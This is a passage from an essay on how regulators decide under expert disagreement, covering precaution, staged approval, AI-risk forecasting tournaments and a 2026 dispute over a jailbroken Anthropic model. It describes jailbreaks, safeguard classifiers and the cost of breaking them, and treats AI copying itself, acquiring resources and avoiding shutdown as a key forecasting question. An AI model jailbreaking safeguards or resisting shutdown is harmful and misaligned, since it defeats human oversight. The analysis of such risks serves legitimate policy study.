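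Sunstein's objection works against a rule that forbids all serious risks, but it is much weaker against a burden of proof. A burden of proof is incomplete, though, until somebody says how much proof is enough. Sunstein's later work is less hostile to precaution than the 2003 article. In *Maximin* (2020), he still calls the worst-case rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, but finds it attractive under some conditions. In 2024 he suggested asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much the government would lose by avoiding it. The answers support precaution in the first column of the table, where €1 million buys protection against an expected loss that might be €20 million. In the second column the protection costs €15 million, so the case for buying it is poor unless the official mostly believes the cautious group.

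Sunstein applies the same reasoning to artificial intelligence, where he thinks people may be unable to assign a probability to horrific harm. Eliminating the worst cases would mean giving up large gains in health, safety and income, so he does not think the possibility of catastrophe is enough on its own to justify doing so.

### Provisional decisions

Approval and refusal need not be final, and an agency that expects to learn more can build that into its decision.

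Regulators can approve a product for a fixed period while experts still disagree. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer research agency classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans, while the European Food Safety Authority judged it unlikely to be a carcinogenic hazard. EU law allowed renewal for up to 15 years, but the EU renewed glyphosate for five years in 2017 and for another ten in 2023. The expiry date forced a fresh review but did not resolve the disagreement between the two bodies. A time limit helps more if the approval also requires the company to finish a specific study before it expires. Aducanumab's approval did require a study, but Biogen dropped the drug before finishing the study.

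A restriction can be provisional too. WTO law allows provisional measures, but a government that uses them must look for better evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time. The European Commission interprets this time limit as depending on scientific progress rather than a fixed date. It adds that governments should not use tight budgets or political priorities to excuse long delays. Otherwise, a government could keep a provisional ban indefinitely by not paying for the research.

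Staged release goes further, by letting some people use a product while others wait. In Manski's formula, the share allowed to use it is the largest possible regret from refusing everyone, divided by the sum of that figure and the largest possible regret from approving for everyone. For the preservative this is 0.9 / (0.9 + 19), so the agency would allow it in about 4.5 per cent of bread. If delay cost €15 million, the share would be 75 per cent. At 4.5 per cent, the largest possible regret falls slightly, from €0.9 million to about €0.86 million, because the agency can no longer be completely wrong.

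Manski (2007), in *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice, With Application To Drug Approval*, proposed using this method for new medicines. A company could sell a drug to a limited number of patients while long trials continued, and the limit would rise as evidence of benefit accumulated. If officials choose the first users at random, the release also works as an experiment. Some people object that this treats similar patients unequally. Manski answers that everyone has the same chance of being selected, though he accepts that they end up with different treatments.

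The formula treats harm as proportional to the number of users. That is reasonable for bread but not for an altered virus, since a single leak could start a pandemic. The food agency would also learn very little from a staged release, because liver cancers might take decades to appear. Monitoring likewise protects people only if harm shows up soon enough for the agency to withdraw the product and reverse most of the damage. The Commission points out that the risk of slow harms can be reduced only at the moment of exposure.

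Regulators could also adopt a rule that takes effect only if a finding specified in advance is made. The toxicologists might agree that approval will lapse if a study of 350 rats per group, at half the original dose, finds a significant rise in tumours. Neither side would have to concede anything now, and each could expect the result to favour it. The Institute for Law & AI describes a similar bargain for AI regulation (LawAI 2026). People who want rules now would agree to wait, and their opponents would commit to rules once AI could do the compliance work cheaply.

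In LawAI's sample wording, a law on risky AI models would take effect a month after the US commerce secretary found that an automated system could identify the models the law covers. The system would have to wrongly include or miss no more than 1 per cent, and cost no more than $10,000 per model. LawAI admits that nothing in the proposal forces the secretary to make the finding. An official who disliked the law could keep it from taking effect by never investigating. A better trigger would set a date for the finding and let someone outside the government demand it.

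Finally, the law can decide who loses if the evidence remains inconclusive. The EU requires approval before anyone may sell a medicine, pesticide or food additive, and treats these products as hazardous until the company shows otherwise. For most other products, consumers or public authorities have to demonstrate the danger, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary of the Commission's policy. The United States long did the same for industrial chemicals. Under a 1976 law, EPA had to prove "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict one, which in Sachs's view crippled the regulation of chemicals. (In 2016 Congress amended the law, and EPA must now make a safety finding before a new chemical goes on sale.)

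Putting the burden of proof on the company breaks ties and also gives the company a reason to produce evidence. In the preservative case, the agency could announce that it will approve once a credible cautious estimate falls below 1 per cent. The company could then work out that the first test would waste money and that a negative result from the second would be enough for approval.

### What the decision should record

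An agency needs written reasons to survive a court challenge, and they can also help whoever has to reopen the question. The Commission wants scientific evaluations to state how reliable the scientists think their assessment is, what remains uncertain, and which assumptions they used in place of missing data. When experts still disagree, the agency should also record the costs it used to set the threshold, each group's estimate, and whether relying on either estimate would have changed the official's decision.

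A bare probability leaves out how much evidence supports it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends also asking experts how strong the evidence is for an outcome and how strong it is against. In its example, you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. The evidence for rolling a star is one-sixth, the evidence against is two-sixths, and the remaining half is ignorance, because three sides are still hidden. Someone who had to give a single number might reasonably say one-third.

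The same question applies to the cautious toxicologists' estimate of 20 per cent. It might rest on thorough evidence, with 20 per cent of the weight pointing to harm and 80 per cent pointing away from it. It might equally rest on very little evidence, with 1 per cent of the weight for harm, 4 per cent against and 95 per cent assigned to ignorance. The official could reasonably make the same decision today in both cases, but new research would probably shift the second estimate much more than the first. These extra numbers are still personal judgements, so the reasons for them should be reported too.

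The dissenters should check the summary of their own view before the agency publishes it. For the preservative, the record might read:

> The agency will wait one year. It assumes that waiting costs €1 million and that approving a harmful product costs €100 million, so it would approve if the probability of harm were below 1 per cent. One group of advisers estimates 0.1 per cent and would approve now. The other estimates 20 per cent. The groups disagree about whether there is a safe dose. The agency gave them equal weight, and would have approved only if it had given the first group more than about 95 per cent of the weight. A negative result from a test with at least 97 per cent sensitivity and at most 5 per cent false positives would reverse this decision. Both groups accepted those figures in advance. The agency will decide again by 30 June next year, with or without new evidence. Each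 group's statement is attached.

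## What structured debate has changed among AI experts

The two groups of toxicologists could agree on a test that would change both their decisions. Experts who disagree about AI risk have looked hard for such a test and found only weak ones. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 per cent, while fellow computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks it is effectively zero. In the survey, the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. This may be because the arguments for concern convince people who study them, or because worried people study them more.

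The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has twice tested what structured debate changes by having opponents learn each other's arguments and recording their forecasts before and after.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar counts 169 participants, of whom 89 were experts and 80 were superforecasters (generalists with outstanding records in forecasting contests). They had incentives to be accurate and to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent.

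Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, since nobody will soon be embarrassed by a wrong forecast for 2100. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. But someone without any such bias would make the same forecasts if they thought AI would become dangerous only when it is far more capable.

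Readers of the results suggested simpler explanations. Participants had discussed AI alongside dozens of other questions, and some of the experts may never have heard the main arguments for concern about AI. The institute designed its next project partly to test these explanations.

### Two months of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration that the institute ran with 22 people in April and May 2023. In the tournament, all 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the institute expected them to put the chance of catastrophe above 10 per cent. It began recruiting them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

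The sceptics read a series of essays on why AI might matter so much this century. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two summarised each other's views and proposed cruxes. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours over the eight weeks, and the median concerned participant for 31.

At the start, the median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10 per cent, and the median concerned participant put it at 25 per cent. By the end, the figures were 0.12 and 20 per cent. The debate caused only part of this small change. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said that governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously than they had expected. Unlike most of the scholars whom Isch and colleagues surveyed, the participants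 could not run an experiment to test their views.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the remaining gap. The groups might have misunderstood each other, expected different events by 2030, expected different events in the longer run, or held different views of the world that had little to do with AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* found moderate evidence against the idea that the two groups disagreed because they misunderstood each other. In a final survey, each group summarised the other's best arguments much as the other group did. A reader of the paper noticed a telling omission in the sceptics' summary, which left out the concerned group's argument that humanity will survive only if many things go right. The sceptics' own leading argument was the reverse, that extinction requires many things to go wrong.

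### How the project scored a crux

Staff and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants then spent about ten minutes on each of 33 cruxes and about an hour on each of four. They forecast how likely each event was and how high they would put the risk of catastrophe if it happened. The researchers used these answers to calculate how high each participant would put the risk if the event did not happen.

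Each question received two scores. The value of information measures how much a person should expect the answer to change their estimate of the risk. It leaves out the costs that a food agency would include when deciding whether to pay for a test. The value of discrimination measures how much the answer should narrow the gap between two people's estimates. Both scores account for probability, so a question about an alarming event scores low if hardly anyone expects the event to happen.

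The question that best narrowed the gap was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". METR is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. This question was the strongest crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael.

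| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

If evaluators find the abilities, Blake and Yael will disagree more, because Yael will become more worried and Blake will barely react. If they find nothing, the gap will shrink. The researchers combine the two forecasts into a 22 per cent chance that evaluators find the abilities, which makes the average future gap about 21.7 points. On the logarithmic scale they use to measure disagreement, the expected reduction is 5.35 per cent, which they convert to 1.2 points.

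The reduction is so small partly because Yael's forecasts for the two outcomes, weighted by how likely Yael thinks each one is, must average 22.9 per cent. Otherwise, Yael should change the current forecast immediately. Yael therefore expects the gap to stay the same on average. Blake, who thinks a bad result is less likely, expects it to narrow to about 20.9 points. If they had agreed about the chance of a bad result, neither would have expected the question to bring them closer.

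Sceptics' low starting estimates also limit how much they can expect to change their minds. Somebody who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent cannot consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of later putting it above 1 per cent. The institute points out that the two sides would probably disagree less already if they could expect a single question to resolve most of their dispute. But it did not ask how participants would react to several surprises at once, which might change their views much more.

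### What each side is waiting for

The table shows median forecasts for five of the questions, with the concerned group first and the sceptics second. "Risk" means the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The medians can come from different people, so they need not average out. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems act according to people's values and intentions.

| Event by 2030 | Chance | Risk if it happens | Risk if it does not |
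|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.8% / 0.1% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.1% | 23.8% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% | 32.4% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 16.7% / 0.02% |
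| The US government requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 80% / 10% | 21% / 0.1% | 21% / 0.1% |

A solution to alignment would remove most of the concerned group's worry but would not change how worried the sceptics are. A demonstration of harm, or a weapon capable of killing everyone, would worry the sceptics. Each group would also respond strongly if people like themselves changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants would assume that such people had learned something important, though deference could also play a part.

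The groups disagreed far more about whether the government would require testing than about most other events. But the median participant in both groups would not change their estimate of the risk of catastrophe, whether or not the government required it. A regulator could therefore learn the answer and still face the same disagreement about catastrophe.

Economic growth was a poor crux for a different reason. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in some year before 2070 was 43 per cent, while the sceptics' was 2 per cent. But ten of the 22 participants would see such growth as a sign of greater danger, eight would see it as a sign of less, and four would not change their forecasts. Some reasoned that AI this useful must be powerful enough to be dangerous, while others reasoned that people must have learned to control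 it.

### Complaints about the wording

Even the best crux may be less clear than it looks. A reader of the institute's summary asked what it means for a model to avoid being shut down. It could mean paying several cloud companies to run spare copies, or breaking into secure computing centres and hiding there, which is much harder. One of the sceptics similarly objected that a model might have the three abilities "only barely". If evaluators announce a positive result in 2029, the concerned group could treat it as the warning they predicted, while the sceptics dismiss it as a technicality.

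The same reader thought the focus on extinction was misleading, and considered extinction perhaps five times less likely than an extremely bad outcome. The project did define existential catastrophe narrowly, as either extinction or a collapse of civilisation to a tiny economy or population for at least a million years. Participants also forecast the chance that AI would kill more than 60 per cent of people within a five-year period before 2100. The median forecast was 32 per cent in the concerned group and 1 per cent among the sceptics. The groups still disagreed widely, but the concerned median was 32 times the sceptical one, compared with more than 160 times for existential catastrophe.

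### The next thousand years

The groups' forecasts were much closer when the institute asked about a longer period and a wider set of harms, including a halving of the population and very low human well-being. The concerned group gave a 40 per cent chance that AI would cause at least one of these within a thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30 per cent. For the period before 2100, the forecasts were 35 and 7.6 per cent.

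Both groups also thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields of mental work. They differed over what would follow. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics thought that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that AI would be slow to gain physical abilities, and that society might decide not to use it widely. (The question was ambiguous too, because people might willingly let trustworthy AI advisers run things, and some participants did not regard displacement as bad.)

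The two groups based these forecasts on different ideas about which history is relevant. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted examples. One reader of the results wondered whether the concerned group reasons this way about everything or only about AI, which might be special pleading. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because the past contains no examples. Both points seem fair, and the project did not test either.

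The gap may not matter for some decisions. One sceptic thought policy should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60 per cent of humanity was 1 or 25 per cent, since "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". For a regulator, that depends on how high the risk must be to justify a particular measure. A cheap reporting rule might be justified at either figure, while a long ban on training new models might not.

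### Who has forecast best so far

A regulator might hope to avoid the argument by trusting whichever side has the better forecasting record. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how accurately participants had predicted them.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. On three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions for AI), the experts had given a 21 to 44 per cent chance to the scores that models reached, and the superforecasters 7 to 20 per cent. In July 2025, AI systems achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this an 8.6 per cent chance of happening by then, and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent.

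Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts did worse. The experts had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Perhaps the experts expected all new technology to arrive sooner, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

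The most important result for a regulator is that forecasters' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with how worried they were about long-run risk up to 2100. Thirty-eight questions is a small sample for ranking people, especially when several of the surprises came from the same burst of AI progress, so a correlation might still appear when more questions resolve in 2030.

Until then, an expert's good record justifies trust only on similar questions, as in Roger Cooke's method of weighting experts. Someone who correctly predicted benchmark scores in 2025 deserves extra weight on what AI will be able to do in 2028, but that record is weak evidence about whether a far more capable system would try to harm people, or whether anybody could stop it.

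The underestimates count against the sceptical argument that 2100 is too soon for AI to become dangerous, but not against the argument that killing everyone is hard. For short-run questions, the regulator would do better to use the median of many forecasts than to look for one exceptional forecaster. In the tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

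### What forecasters expected in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from summer 2025 with answers from April and May 2026. Panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap between them.

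That is more convergence than the 2023 debate achieved, although the question was easier to agree on and the people were different. Nine months of watching AI develop may have brought the groups closer than two months of debate did. By 2026 the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts on one measure. They thought that by 2028 AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80 per cent reliability. The experts' median forecast was 2030.

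The next survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), ran from 19 May to 10 June. It asked for the chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62 per cent, the median superforecaster 70 per cent and the median member of the public 35 per cent. Assuming such an event happens, experts and superforecasters gave an even chance that it would come by 2035 and a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Most expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

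Panelists also considered a catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the world's population dies within five years because of AI. The experts' median forecasts depended heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

By 2100 the risk is five times higher with rapid progress. Regulators can't assume this is the benefit of slowing AI down, because a world where progress happens to be slow may differ in other ways from one where governments slow it down. But the panel's reasoning offers some support for delay. Optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress is riskier because it leaves less time to adapt.

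The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. The experts gave a 25 per cent chance of this by 2028. Those who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, while others thought such voluntary restraint would make government action less likely. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute did not count the suspension because the models had already been released.

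### When a vote share is not a probability

An earlier question about how fast AI would progress caused an argument in 2025. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress and predicted what share of the panel would choose each as the best match for reality at the end of 2030. The average expert predicted that 23 per cent of the panel would choose rapid progress, and the institute first reported this as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress.

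In the discussion of the panel's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, critics objected that the share of panelists expected to choose a scenario is different from the probability of that scenario. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55 per cent of the vote may be 90 per cent sure that the candidate will win. The institute accepted the point and changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23 per cent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

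Critics also thought the "slow" scenario was too ambitious to be the lowest option, since it included AI that could do about half of eight-hour freelance programming jobs. One of the report's authors replied that panelists only had to pick the best match, and that some thought the slow scenario had already come true. Forecasts based on a scenario should be interpreted cautiously when informed people disagree about whether it describes the present.

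Small changes in a question's format can affect the answers even more when the risk is tiny. In a survey the institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent when people answered with a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. An agency that relies on such numbers should ask the question in more than one way.

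### Two rival camps write together

Some opponents have written down what they agree on without a forecasting exercise. In April 2025 one group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly becomes superhuman. The same month Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did. At a workshop that July, members of both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none.

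The result was a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). Both camps think AI may soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks but still fail in 2029 at chores such as booking a flight. They also think AI will probably not match the best humans at virtually everything before 2029. Agreement does not guarantee accuracy, since both sides in the tournament underestimated AI.

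The policies both camps support may be more useful to a regulator because they do not depend on one forecast being right. Both want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They would not let current AI systems control critical infrastructure, and they want governments to watch for rapid improvements that a company keeps secret.

The main disagreement is about what happens once AI can do AI research. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written from the *AI 2027* side, expects a loop of self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and calls this difference "paradigmatic". Kapoor and Narayanan think the need to learn from the real world would hold back such a loop, but they accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself. In November 2025 the two camps said they were working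 together on measurements that would show which forecast was coming true.

### Which disputes evidence could narrow

The disputes most open to evidence are about what AI can do and how fast it is improving. Tests produce new results every few months, and experts and superforecasters have revised their expectations as AI has improved. Whether automated research speeds up AI progress also looks testable within a few years. The *AI 2027* camp has given a date range, and its opponents have said which result would count against their own view.

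Evidence about dangerous behaviour should help too, but only if the two sides first agree on how to judge it. They would need to decide whether a model that rents a few spare servers has avoided shutdown, and whether a failed escape counts as a warning or as proof that safeguards work. Without that agreement, the METR question could end like the bisphenol A study, in which both sides accepted the data but disagreed about what counted as harm.

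Other disputes depend mainly on people's starting assumptions. No test before 2030 can show whether AI is more like the arrival of a more capable species or the slow spread of electricity, or how far to trust an argument with many untested steps. Evidence can still gradually weaken these assumptions, for instance if advances in AI keep arriving sooner than the sceptics expect or AI keeps behaving better than the concerned group fears. But people who think the real danger begins only with much more capable systems can reasonably say that today's models are not yet a test of their view.

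## Choosing a procedure for a disputed AI risk

In June 2026 the US government faced a dispute over what one AI model could do and whether its safeguards worked. Evidence could have narrowed the dispute within days, since these questions are much easier to test than what AI might do by 2100. Officials acted before they and the company had agreed on a test, and the public lost access to the model for almost three weeks.

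### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It gave Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards meant to block dangerous hacking requests. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way to get a model to do something its safeguards should prevent.

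According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. They referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, declined to say what it had told the government.

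The next day officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models. Anthropic says they did not explain the threat. An official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. That evening the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

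Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy Anthropic's models. He gave no basis for thinking the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on AI models unprecedented. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the legal basis was very shaky because Congress had not written export control powers for systems that people use remotely.

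Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* objected that the jailbreak had turned up only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. The company argued that if the government withdrew every model with a narrow jailbreak, hardly any developer could release a new model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

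Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, gave the closest thing to an independent reading of Amazon's report. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the researchers had found. Her opinion is weaker evidence because Anthropic chose to show her the report, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed a letter supporting the company.

### What the later tests found

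On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

Most of the technical account comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic used less capable models to repeat the work in Amazon's report, and several found the same flaws. Amazon had also got Fable 5 to demonstrate how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried, at least eight, could do the same.

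Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests and blocks suspicious ones. It stops the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. A less capable model answers those requests instead.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models, tested the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", including the earlier safeguards that had prompted the shutdown.

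In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI (S&P Global, 2026). He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision and said the law did not require them to.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government had not published the order or its reasons. The public knows of Lutnick's letters through reporters who saw copies, and of CAISI's verdict through Anthropic. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* could not establish which changes or assurances had persuaded officials to relent. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026),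 from the Washington think tank CNAS, says officials heard that several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5, but Anthropic's tests covered only Amazon's report.

Officials may also have been worried about Anthropic's customers. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users that the government had approved, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the firm had quickly cut off one such company when the government asked. If customers were the main concern, testing Fable 5's safeguards could not have resolved it.

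On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked which tests the department had relied on, who had run them, whether officials had held rival models to the same standard, and what would lead the department to lift the controls. A regulator should be able to answer such questions on the day it restricts a model.

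### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale with four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond tools already available, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic later published a draft and asked for criticism. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system similar to the one security specialists use for software flaws (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*).

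Anthropic and the officials disagreed about the first criterion in June, so a shared scale would at least have focused them on the same question. But the companies that would be judged on the scale are writing it. Officials also cannot use a score alone to decide when to suspend a model, because that depends on the limit of risk they are willing to accept. They should set that limit themselves.

### Why AI disputes are harder than food additives

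AI systems change before most of these procedures can be completed. Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, described one such change on a panel recorded in Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026). At the start of 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute could find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks many kinds of harmful answer, in minutes. A year later, it needed seven to ten hours for the newest models. A science court that took 16 months, as the aspartame board did, would have ruled on safeguards that were no longer in use.

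Companies also hold most of the evidence. A toxicologist who doubts a rat study can repeat it, but an outsider can examine an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell point out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong.

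Some secrecy is justified. Publishing a working jailbreak helps attackers, and officials may have intelligence about foreign hackers that must stay secret. The public cross-examination that Kantrowitz's science court depended on is therefore often impossible.

Neutral experts are scarce. Casper and colleagues cite research in which a large majority of computer science academics had worked for big technology companies or taken money from them. The law professor Gillian Hadfield writes in *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that independent testers such as METR depend on whatever access they can negotiate. A tester who publishes a harsh verdict may worry about getting access to the next model.

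Finally, there is little data on disasters, and a clean record can mislead. Casper and colleagues mention that the space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Even if each flight had a 28 per cent chance of disaster, a shuttle would complete nine in a row about one time in twenty. A few years without an AI catastrophe is similarly weak evidence about the next model, especially if it can do things its predecessors could not.

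### Which procedure for which question

An argument about an AI model usually combines several questions, and an agency should separate them before choosing a procedure. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Question | Procedure | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Can this model do X? Does this safeguard hold? | Joint testing against thresholds agreed in advance | Days or weeks |
| How likely is serious misuse in the next year? | Structured expert judgement | One to six weeks |
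| Could people lose control of far more capable AI? | Published cruxes, with triggers for action | Months to agree, then years of monitoring |
| How much risk is acceptable? | Public deliberation | About three months |
| Which side is right about a narrow claim, on existing evidence? | Written exchange, then a small science court if necessary | Two weeks to several months |
| Is this safety report sound? | Red-team/blue-team review | One to three months |

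Joint testing works well for disputes about a model's abilities and safeguards because testers can repeat tests quickly. The toxicologists would have needed about 6,700 rats per group to detect a small effect, but testers can put 6,700 requests to a model without waiting two years for the results. Agreeing on what counts as dangerous is harder. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, as a margin around the dangerous ones. It thought Amazon's researchers had got answers only to requests in this margin, while officials thought the jailbreak had unlocked dangerous abilities. Both could have studied the same answers and still disagreed, as the bisphenol A scientists did about the same rats. The two sides should therefore choose the tasks and the comparison models beforehand, and have people grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

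The threshold also has to account for attackers who try repeatedly. Suppose a jailbreak works once in a hundred tries, and each attempt is independent. Testers making 300 attempts would miss it about 5 per cent of the time, and an attacker making 100 would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A 99 per cent blocking rate is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, unless the company notices repeated attempts or the answers that get through are useless. Anthropic says these answers lack the detail an attacker would need, and a joint test could check that.

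Testing cannot prove that a safeguard will hold, so testers should report how much effort it took to break the safeguard, or how much they spent without breaking it. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) did this for four models in July. It found that the safeguards on Fable 5 and one rival held, while those on the other two models each cost less than $300 to break.

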